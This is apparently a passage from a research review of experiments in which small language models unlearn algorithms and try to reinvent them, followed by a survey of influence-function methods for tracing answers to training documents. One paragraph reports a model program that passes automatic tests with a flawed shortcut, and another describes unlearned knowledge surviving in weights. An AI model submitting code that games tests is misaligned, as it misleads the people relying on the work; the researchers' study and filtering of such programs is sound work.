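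To measure forgetting, Zhao and colleagues asked about 50 further questions per algorithm, and the judge read both the reasoning and the answer. On average, it found no knowledge of the algorithm in 96.0% of cases for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90.0% for Gemma. These figures somewhat overstate forgetting because the judge was instructed to count unclear answers as forgetting. They measure only recall, not whether the model can carry out the procedure.

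### A programming problem with a time limit

For each algorithm, the researchers wrote eight versions of a problem that it solves efficiently. The prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm describes a network of one-way connections, asks for the shortest distance from one node to every other node, and tells the model to derive "a brand-new approach". The running time must grow no faster than N² + M, where N is the number of nodes and M is the number of connections.

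A program succeeds if it gives the right output on every test within a time limit, which is the running time of a reference program plus 0.1 seconds. The model gets up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, a second copy of the same unlearned model explains what went wrong without giving the solution. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three levels of help:

- With no hint, the model sees only the problem.
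- A general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm suggests repeatedly picking the unvisited node that seems closest to the start.
- A step-by-step hint describes the whole procedure in words.

A flawed program can pass automatic tests. One task was to find the element that fills more than half of a list, using almost no memory. The textbook solution, the Boyer–Moore majority vote, reads the list once and cancels out pairs of different elements. Gemma's program instead checked up to 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. It passed the tests, but someone who knew the formula could build a list on which it fails. The researchers therefore read every accepted program and discarded the incorrect ones.

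### Two attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm

In one failed attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking started with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly goes over every connection to update distances. On a dense network its running time grows with N³, so the program ran out of time. In round 10, the model considered processing nodes in order of their current distance, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm. It dismissed the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm" and submitted Bellman–Ford again. By round 20, it suspected a mistake in the problem's time requirement.

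A successful attempt also started badly, with the model writing that it was stuck, submitting a program that treated every connection as having length 1, and then trying Bellman–Ford. In round 4, it wrote that it could meet the limit "if we don't use a heap" and instead scan all unprocessed nodes for the nearest one. This is Dijkstra's algorithm, and the program passed.

The remark about the heap suggests that the model was partly remembering Dijkstra's algorithm. A heap is a data structure for quickly finding the smallest item, and many textbook versions of the algorithm use one. Somebody inventing the algorithm from scratch would have less reason to rule out a heap. Dijkstra's algorithm also had the lowest forgetting rate of the 20 in all three models, at 72.1% in this model.

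Feedback mostly helped the models to persist. Without it, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote less and less in later rounds, and its average success rate was 20.5%, compared with 30.1% with feedback. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the feedback, the rate rose to 36.6%. The model solved ten of the 20 algorithms at least once in all three settings, so better feedback made success more frequent but didn't help it solve any new ones.

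### Which algorithms the models recovered

The table gives the average percentage of successful trials across the 20 algorithms:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
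| Gemma-4-12B, original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, none of the three unlearned models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms. The averages hide large differences between algorithms, as these success rates without hints show:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before → after | Gemma-4-12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kadane | 100 → 96.1 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
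| Dijkstra | 100 → 55.5 | 52.3 → 88.3 |
| Prim | 99.2 → 0 | 85.9 → 3.1 |
| Majority vote | 96.1 → 0 | 95.3 → 0 |
| Pollard's rho | 75.0 → 0 | 88.3 → 0 |
| Strassen | 0 → 0 | 60.9 → 0 |

Kadane's algorithm finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum. At each number x, it needs only one rule:

best sum ending here = max(x, best sum ending one place earlier + x)

A model can plausibly find this by thinking about the problem. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices by cutting each into four blocks and combining the blocks with seven multiplications instead of the obvious eight. The seven products, such as (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂), are hard to guess. Pollard's rho finds a factor of a large number by generating a pseudo-random sequence until it repeats in a way that reveals the factor.

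Neither Qwen model solved Strassen's problem without hints even before unlearning, so their zeros can't be attributed to unlearning, and only Gemma's fall from 60.9% is informative about its effect.

When the prompt included a step-by-step description of the algorithm, the unlearned models could usually turn it into a working program. The original models sometimes did worse with such a hint. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate on the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, fell from 44.5% without a hint to 1.6% with full instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model normally writes a version from memory and makes more mistakes when it follows a description instead. Maveli and colleagues similarly found that adding example code or hints to their prompts lowered accuracy on algorithms that a model had already learned.

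### Is the recovery rate an upper bound?

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on what these models could invent. Unlearning probably leaves some knowledge behind. If that knowledge can only help, a model that had never read about the algorithm should do no better.

There is good evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge behind. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts. Yet its accuracy on them rose to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, which means that most of the facts were still in the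 weights after unlearning.

Hidden facts can also show up in the activations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to write answers from the activations at a chosen layer, and tested it on questions it had not seen. When asked for the year of a party, an unlearned Llama 2 model answered 2004, but the decoder produced the correct year, 2005, from activations three layers before the end. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that such knowledge returns easily because most unlearning methods mainly change the strongest directions in the activations, which retraining quickly restores.

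A more direct approach is to edit the weights that store a concept. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) broke the output weights of the feed-forward layers into features, picked out those related to a concept such as Harry Potter, and reversed them wherever they were strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about the erased concepts fell to 7.7% of its original level. After retraining on related text that did not contain the answers, it rose to 65.4%, compared with 93.2% for RMU, a leading unlearning method, so the erasure was harder to undo but still incomplete. Accuracy on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, also fell, to 87.6% of its original level.

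These experiments concern facts and topics. Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't work for abilities such as programming, because practising on some problems also teaches a model to solve others. Algorithms probably also remain in the weights after unlearning, but this hasn't been established.

The upper bound may not hold, because leftover knowledge may not be the only difference between an unlearned model and one that had never read about the algorithm. The judge also penalised answers in which the model derived the algorithm afresh, so the model may have learned to avoid the line of thought that leads to it. A model that had never read about the algorithm would not have learned to do this. The failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, in which the model reached the central idea and dropped it, could be an example, although an ordinary mistake would look the same.

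Zhao and colleagues address a related worry, that the models might refuse to work on these problems. They kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and step-by-step hints restored most of the lost performance. This shows that an unlearned model can write the program when given the idea, but not that it is still free to propose the idea itself.

Unlearning can also damage unrelated knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of the questions they generated, even though standard benchmarks showed little harm. In Zhao's experiment, benchmark scores sometimes fell too. Gemma's score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 82.2% originally, 53.3%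 after it unlearned the Hungarian algorithm and 45.6% after it unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which is used in file compression. This wider loss may partly explain why it failed to recover these two algorithms.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which existing methods tend either to leave knowledge that a prompt can recover by emphasising the right keywords, or to destroy too much else.

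Some success rates rose after unlearning. Gemma's rate on the Dijkstra problem rose from 52.3% to 88.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rose from 2.3% to 8.6%. With step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rate on breadth-first search, a simpler way of finding shortest paths, rose from 1.6% to 75.0%. Removing knowledge would not normally have this effect. For Dijkstra's algorithm, one possible reason is that the original models tended to submit the version with a heap, which is too slow on dense networks.

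The recovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of a model that had never read about the algorithm. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed a stricter version of this test for scientific results, which would remove both the result and the knowledge that directly leads to it. The models that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm still knew Prim's, which is almost the same procedure.

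### Blocking the names

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues prevented a model from writing algorithms' names without changing its weights. A model calculates each token's probability from a score, and setting that score to minus infinity makes the probability zero.

To decide which tokens to block, the researchers let a model work on the eight versions of a problem and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to find every algorithm name in its answers. They blocked the first token of each name, then repeated the process because the models worked around the blocks. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking could no longer write "Dijkstra", it wrote "Dijsktra" and then "DJikstra". After up to three rounds and a manual check, the model's list of blocked tokens for this problem had 42 entries, including the beginnings of "Prim", "Bellman" and other algorithm names.

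The researchers tested four reasoning models without hints, including two larger ones that they had not put through unlearning:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall | Algorithms solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 22.8 | 28% | 19 → 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 31.4 | 39% | 20 → 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 17.9 | 19% | 20 → 20 |
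| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 20.8 | 21% | 20 → 20 |

The average fall is 23.2 percentage points, or 26.9% in relative terms. The "19–39%" in the paper's abstract is the range of relative falls. Average coverage, the share of algorithms that a model solved at least once, fell by only 6.3 points, from 98.8% to 92.5%. The models mostly became less reliable, and the two larger ones could still solve all 20 problems.

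Success rates fell most on some of the harder algorithms. On Pollard's rho and the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, both smaller models' rates fell from between 69.5% and 93.0% to zero. On Manacher's algorithm, which finds the longest palindrome in a text, their rates fell from 94.5% to 18.0% and 29.7%. Success on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hardly changed. The larger models were sometimes surprisingly vulnerable on familiar problems. For example, Gemma-4-31B solved the Dijkstra problem in only 28.1% of trials.

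With algorithm names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still described picking the node with the smallest current distance on the Dijkstra problem, and its program was accepted. The Stoer–Wagner problem is to find the set of connections with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Normally the model named the algorithm and wrote it correctly, but with names blocked, its first program found only the lowest-weight cut that separates a single node from the rest.

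### Names as retrieval cues

Zhao and colleagues conclude that names act as retrieval cues. The words "Stoer–Wagner algorithm" often appear online next to a program that implements it, so once a reasoning model has written the name, the program's text becomes easier to predict. Without the name, the model has to find the program from the problem some other way.

However, a model can produce the programs without using the names. With names blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the majority vote problem in 96.1% of trials, as often as before, but it never recovered the algorithm after unlearning.

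Part of the fall may also come from blocking tokens that are useful in ordinary programs and explanations. The 42 blocked tokens include the single letters "d" and "f" and the beginning of the word "Short". Blocking lowered scores by an average of 3.7 points on a general programming benchmark and 6.0 points on AIME25. Both losses are much smaller than the 23.2-point fall, so losing the names themselves probably matters. But the researchers took the tokens from answers to the problems they were testing, so blocking them might do more harm there than on the other benchmarks. A better comparison would be to block tokens from the same answers that are equally common but not part of any name.

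Work on prompts also suggests that naming an algorithm affects which one a model uses. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) asked 15 model configurations to write programs for tasks with several valid algorithms, and added details to the prompts that should not affect the choice. When the prompt described an academic, 43% of programs for Fibonacci numbers used matrix exponentiation, a sophisticated method, compared with none when it described a junior programmer. Naming the desired algorithm controlled the choice more reliably than the other remedies they tried.

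Even with the algorithm named in every prompt, the 15 models that Maveli and colleagues tested passed only 41.2% of the tests on average. For the same model and algorithm, accuracy could fall by more than ten points when the prompt gave a graph as a matrix instead of a list of connections. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure was a program that ran normally but gave the wrong answer. The name seems to influence which program a model writes more than whether the details are correct.

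### Hard algorithms and rare ones

Zhao and colleagues compared recovery after unlearning with difficulty ratings from Luogu, a website for competitive programmers. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3, but none recovered any of the six rated 4 to 7. The exception among the easier ones is the majority vote, a very short program that depends on a trick.

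Harder algorithms are probably also rarer online, so the pattern could reflect how often each algorithm appeared in the training data. Zhao and colleagues mention both difficulty and frequency as explanations for the effect of blocking names. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare equally difficult algorithms that appear in the data at different rates.

Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms come close to such a pair. Both are rated 3, and both repeatedly add one node to a growing set. Prim's algorithm, which connects all nodes with the smallest total edge weight, adds the node joined to the set by the lowest-weight edge, while Dijkstra's adds the node with the smallest total distance from the start. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 55.5% of trials and Prim's in none, although it should still have known the other algorithm in each case. Its forgetting rates were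 72.1% for Dijkstra's and 100% for Prim's. Such a large gap between similar procedures suggests that some recoveries depend on how well the unlearning worked. Algorithms that are very common in the corpus may be harder to suppress, but each unlearning run was done only once, so chance may also have played a part.

Zhao and colleagues write that current systems have "limited ability" to make foundational innovations in algorithms, but they applied unlearning only to models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model in the naming experiment had 31 billion. Their results don't show that the much more capable frontier systems, which produced new mathematics in 2026, have the same limitation.

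### Do default answers follow a textbook search?

A model might also follow a textbook procedure when the prompt contains neither its name nor a request for it. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, looked for this in puzzles with several correct answers. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara must each work on a different day, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and Ben can't work on Wednesday. Four arrangements are possible, and the one that a search reaches first depends on its order:

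| Search order | First choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Ann takes Monday | Ann Monday, Ben Tuesday, Cara Wednesday |
| Fewest options first | Ben takes Monday | Ben Monday, Ann Tuesday, Cara Wednesday |

The minimum-remaining-values heuristic, a standard rule in textbooks on constraint problems, is to start with whoever has the fewest options. This helps a search find dead ends early.

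Hou and Tang gave six open-weight models puzzles with five items, five values and up to six solutions. Each model tended to repeat the same answer, and different models often preferred the same one. The models could also find the other solutions, and nearly always did when an added fact ruled out the rest.

Before running the models on new puzzles, the researchers wrote down the answer each search order would give. Where the two orders gave different answers, the textbook rule matched the models' answers more often than name order did in all six models, by 26 to 45 percentage points. In the three models on which the researchers had developed the idea, the textbook rule matched 42% to 48% of answers, and name order matched 11% to 16%. Both searches try values in the order the prompt lists them, so reversing the list should change the answer. In these three models, reversing it raised the share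 of the newly predicted answer by 42 to 49 percentage points.

A simpler explanation for the match could be that the models choose the item that the prompt mentions most. Every fact in these puzzles rules out one value for one item, so the item mentioned most also has the fewest options. When Hou and Tang repeated some facts to separate mentions from options, the answers of all four models tested followed the number of options. When they used a different kind of fact to separate them, only two of the four models clearly followed the number of options. The preferred order also depended on the task. For scheduling meetings, five of the six models favoured the earliest possible time, and for planning trips, the rule of fewest options did not predict the answers.

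Hou and Tang stress that the rule describes which answer a model gives, not how it computes that answer. Even a mixture of eight search procedures accounted for only 52% to 80% of the answers, and the rest looked like random choices. All six models wrote out their reasoning, and when the researchers made four of them answer directly, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The models may have learnt the rule of starting with the most restricted item from textbook descriptions, or from the many worked puzzles in which people follow it without naming it.

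## Tracing mathematical answers to training documents

We can't tell from a model's answers whether it learnt a procedure from descriptions or from worked examples. Data attribution addresses this by estimating which training documents made a given answer more probable. The most detailed such study concerns school mathematics, where a corpus is likely to contain both formulas and worked problems.

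### What would change without one document?

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for every document in a corpus of three billion would take three billion training runs. An *influence function* instead uses the finished model to estimate how removing a document would change the answers.

Suppose a model has a single parameter m and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − m)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, m = 3. There, the pulls on m cancel out, because 6 pulls it up by 3 while 1 and 2 pull it down by 2 and 1. Removing the 6 leaves a downward pull of 3, or 1 when averaged over the original three numbers. How far m moves depends on the curvature of the average loss, which measures how quickly the pull weakens as m moves. The curvature in this example is 1, so m moves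 by an estimated −1, from 3 to 2.

The true answer is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The estimate is off because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. With two of the three terms left, the curvature drops to ⅔, and the same pull moves m by 1.5. This error shrinks as the dataset grows. With a million numbers, the estimated effect of removing one is off by one part in a million, but removing a third of them would bring the error back.

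In a language model, the pull of a document d is its gradient g(d), a list that shows how the document's loss changes with each parameter. The curvature becomes a table called the Hessian, H, with a row and a column for every parameter. If there are N documents, removing d changes the parameters by about

Δθ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g(d)

The effect on an answer a depends on whether this shift raises or lowers the answer's loss, so the score is

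influence of d on a = g(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(d)

A positive score means the answer would become less probable without the document. The score is a first-order estimate because it assumes that the pull and the curvature stay as they are at the end of training.

In the toy case, training reaches a single best value of m. Developers stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. Influence estimates for neural networks have therefore often disagreed with the results of retraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) interpret the score more narrowly, as an estimate of how the trained model would shift if the document counted slightly more while the model's parameters and outputs stayed close to their present values. They expect such a score to miss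 abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. A document that helped to start a mechanism early in training could therefore have a low score at the end.

### The EK-FAC approximation

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation possible for large models with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

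1. It substitutes a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse.
2. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix.
3. It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.
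4. The two small matrices pick out a set of directions in the layer's parameters. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction again, because the product of the two matrices gives only a rough value.

The researchers apply the inverse to the answer's gradient once and compare the result with each document's gradient. They must still compute a gradient for every document, so ranking a whole corpus for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining. In practice, researchers rank a sample of documents and process many questions at once.

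Grosse and colleagues used the method on four Anthropic research models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million text sequences for most of their questions. They found that the most influential text for larger models was related to the question more abstractly. One question was how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, an influential sequence came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest, the top sequence was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

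They also gave the models part of a binary search program whose variables had been renamed A, B, C and D. (Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range.) An influential sequence for the smallest model repeated those letters, while the third-ranked sequence for the largest was a binary search program in Java with ordinary variable names. The largest model seems to have drawn on a program that described the same procedure but shared almost no text with the prompt. But these examples are hand-picked, and no single sequence had much effect. The Java program's score of 0.015 means that another copy of it would raise the logarithm of the answer's probability by only that amount.

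### The documents behind a slope problem

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models answer mathematical and factual questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

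Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the 7B model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the 35B model. The researchers chose types of problems that the models solved correctly at least 80% of the time. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores cover the whole written answer.

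#### Correlations between questions

If a model applies a common procedure to slope problems, the same documents should matter for each one, whereas there should be little overlap if it retrieves a separate memory for each problem. To test this, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope problems and 0.06 between factual questions.

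Slope problems also resemble each other in wording, which could produce a correlation by itself. To check this, the researchers added control questions that looked similar but gave the answer away, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The correlation between one of these and the slope problems averaged only 0.05. They then counted the pairs within each type that correlated more strongly than any question of that type did with questions from the comparison sets:

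| Model | Type of question | Pairs above this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Two-step sums | 84 of 190 |
| 7B | Slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35B | Slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35B | Linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 7B | Facts | 5 of 780 |
| 35B | Facts | 0 of 780 |

The evidence for a shared procedure is good for slopes but weak for linear equations, where the researchers attribute most of the correlation to superficial similarities. Format can strongly affect the correlation. The two factual questions with the highest correlation, 0.63, asked for the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva. All they share is that both are short "what" questions with a one-word answer in quotation marks.

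#### Where the answers appear

For each question, Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model, which was given more obscure factual questions. For the reasoning questions, they found only two answers with the 7B model, each spread over separate documents, and none with the 35B model.

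This would mean little if the sample did not contain the answers to the reasoning questions. The researchers searched part of it and found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 two-step sums in documents outside the top 500. One such document contained 5 + 4 = 9 and ranked 2,140th for a problem that needed this sum. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps. The absence of answers from the top 500 is therefore reasonable evidence against retrieval for two-step sums, but not for slopes, because the search found so few answers that could have been retrieved.

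#### Descriptions or demonstrations?

For slope problems, the top documents often contain the method. Ruis and colleagues found documents that give it in code or mathematics among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 problems with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. There were 20 different documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One of them was a JavaScript function with this line:

> const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);

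Another was a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line through two points, and the correct option was the same formula. Both are descriptions because they state the rule without applying it to any numbers.

A worksheet on the order of operations ranked among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. It mostly demonstrates the method, with solutions such as "Multiply: 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 6 + 24". By comparison, a trivia quiz that gives the height of Mount Everest ranked among the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

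The wider rankings also mix the two kinds of text. The researchers had a larger model, Command R+, label the top 500 documents for each question. For the slope questions, it chose "similar arithmetic operations on similar numbers" more often than any of the labels for explaining or calculating a slope. The labels are rough, and the researchers had to drop one, "reasoning traces", because Command R+ applied it to almost everything.

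The model may not have learnt to calculate slopes from the JavaScript function, despite the function's high score. Asked for the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model wrote out the coordinates, the differences 47 − 28 = 19 and 74 − 93 = −19, and their ratio. Much of this text is standard wording about how to find a slope. A document could raise the probability of the whole answer by making that wording more likely, without helping the model to subtract 28 from 47. The score doesn't distinguish between help with the wording and help with the arithmetic. The function may have helped the model recall the method, while arithmetic text helped it do the calculation.

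#### Individual documents and code

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The amount of influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. This fits less well with a result for the 35B model, where the most influential documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. That result may be noise, since the top document in the most extreme case was unrelated to the question.

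Code was much more common among the influential documents than in the corpus. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, was overrepresented in the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, relative to its share of the corpus, by a factor of 50 for the 7B model and 62 for the 35B model. Other sources of code were overrepresented by a factor of about two.

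Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers *less* probable, and among the influential documents for the control questions, which required no reasoning. These results don't justify concluding that code simply helps models reason. Code evidently affects answers of this style, but the study doesn't show which code is useful or why.

#### What the study leaves out

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is only part of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on documents too rare to appear in it. They consider this unlikely because the top documents in the sample were clearly relevant and the same ones mattered for many questions. A model also seems unlikely to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

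The calculation covers only the weights in the feed-forward layers and treats attention as fixed, so it leaves out any influence a training document has on how the model selects which numbers to combine. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured how much a similar omission reduced the accuracy of EK-FAC's estimates in a tiny language model. The estimates scored 0.612 with all the weights and 0.523 with the feed-forward weights alone.

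Ruis and colleagues also computed the documents' gradients with the base models and the answers' gradients with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. This assumes that fine-tuning did not significantly change the curvature. They did not search the fine-tuning data, which may also contain worked mathematics.

Most importantly, nobody pretrained the models again without the slope documents. The study therefore shows that text about the procedure ranks highly by one estimate of influence. The claim in its title, that procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning, is stronger than this evidence supports.

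### Removing the top-ranked documents

Ruis and colleagues did test EK-FAC by retraining, but on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes some arithmetic. They then removed 2,000 examples and repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random, 43% when they chose the examples by simply comparing gradients, and 38% when they used EK-FAC. So EK-FAC can find examples that affect accuracy, at least when all the relevant training is recent and the dataset is small.

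Tracing a model's behaviour to its pretraining data is harder. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Leaving out the top-ranked 10% of documents lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half the corpus lowered it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed local toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text, which obscured the useful information in the estimates. When the researchers scored tokens instead of documents and penalised the worst passages during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

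Such tests are rare because they require so much computation. To measure the effect of removing single examples from a set of 1,024 short texts, *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2-small 2,550 times. It removed 50 examples, one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds because the randomness of training can easily hide the effect of one example. A check that needs less computation is to train the finished model a little more on the top-ranked documents and see whether the answer becomes more probable. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this "tail-patch" test and compares it with retraining from scratch. The tail-patch test measures what a document can still add, which may differ from what it contributed during the original training.

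Matlin and colleagues similarly distinguish what data has contributed from what it would be worth in future. A model that has already learnt the slope formula may gain nothing from another thousand pages about it. This distinction matters for Ruis and colleagues' suggestion that developers could concentrate on high-quality text that demonstrates procedures in diverse tasks. Their rankings make this worth testing, but can't show that a model trained on more of such text would reason better.

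### Can influence functions find the right documents?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the harshest assessment of influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7B models on data in which they expected certain examples to be the most influential, then checked whether those examples received the highest influence scores. In one test, about 8% of the examples were harmful. When the fine-tuned Llama 2 gave a harmful answer, each of three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time. Simply looking for training examples with similar activations succeeded 97.7% of the time. But on arithmetic word problems, the influence methods found an example of the same type at least 94% of the time.

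Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they trained only a small set of added weights, so the result may not carry over to the Cohere models. But they did test LiSSA, which was about as accurate as EK-FAC in Grosse's comparison, so the difference in method is not enough on its own to dismiss their result.

They also argue that the definition is flawed, because a change in parameters is a poor guide to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved the parameters equally far, yet the model answered 0.48% of harmful requests after the first and 90.95% after the second. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and two equally large changes in different directions can have very different effects.

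In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why attribution fails. They fine-tuned a 4B model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time when a single document stated each fact, but when 50 documents did, only 45% of its top 50 were correct. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the question's wording lowered its score further. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

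Part of the problem is that the evidence for a fact usually occupies a few tokens, while the score averages over the whole document. The standard loss, −log p, makes this worse because each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The tokens that state a fact therefore count less as the model learns it, and almost nothing once the model predicts them with confidence. Yu and colleagues replaced this loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the factor, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across several methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

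This suggests another explanation for one of Ruis's results. A 7B model probably predicts the 9 in "5 + 4 = 9" with near certainty, and obscure facts with less confidence. Documents that contain the sum could then receive low scores even if the model had learnt the sum from them. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient before searching for answers. This may reduce the problem, but a single confidently predicted token in a long document would still add little to the score. Repeating the search with the corrected loss would show whether documents containing the answers to the reasoning steps move up the ranking.

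Yu's experiments used fine-tuning, where invented facts are easy to control. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed all sentences with a chosen property from the data, and trained again. The properties were grammatical patterns, such as the match between "boy" and "himself", and facts, such as the capital of Poland. When only the first model had learnt the property, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

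The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but not all of them had the property itself, and the share that did varied with the property, model size and method. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining data, including Ruis's, never isolated the property or verified that the model had learnt it from the documents they found. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test mathematical procedures, which would be harder to isolate. Sentences with reflexive pronouns are easy to filter out, but a model could learn about slopes from physics lessons, plotting software or any table with a rate of change.

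### Searching for the same words

Another kind of tool searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.5 seconds. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system highlights the longest and most unusual phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the corpus and shows up to ten documents for each.

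In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem from AIME 2024. The system found one step of the model's solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, word for word in the post-training data. Ruis and colleagues left out this kind of data. The model may have reproduced the step from memorized text, or it may have calculated it and written it in the same standard notation. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a matching document as a cause of the answer.

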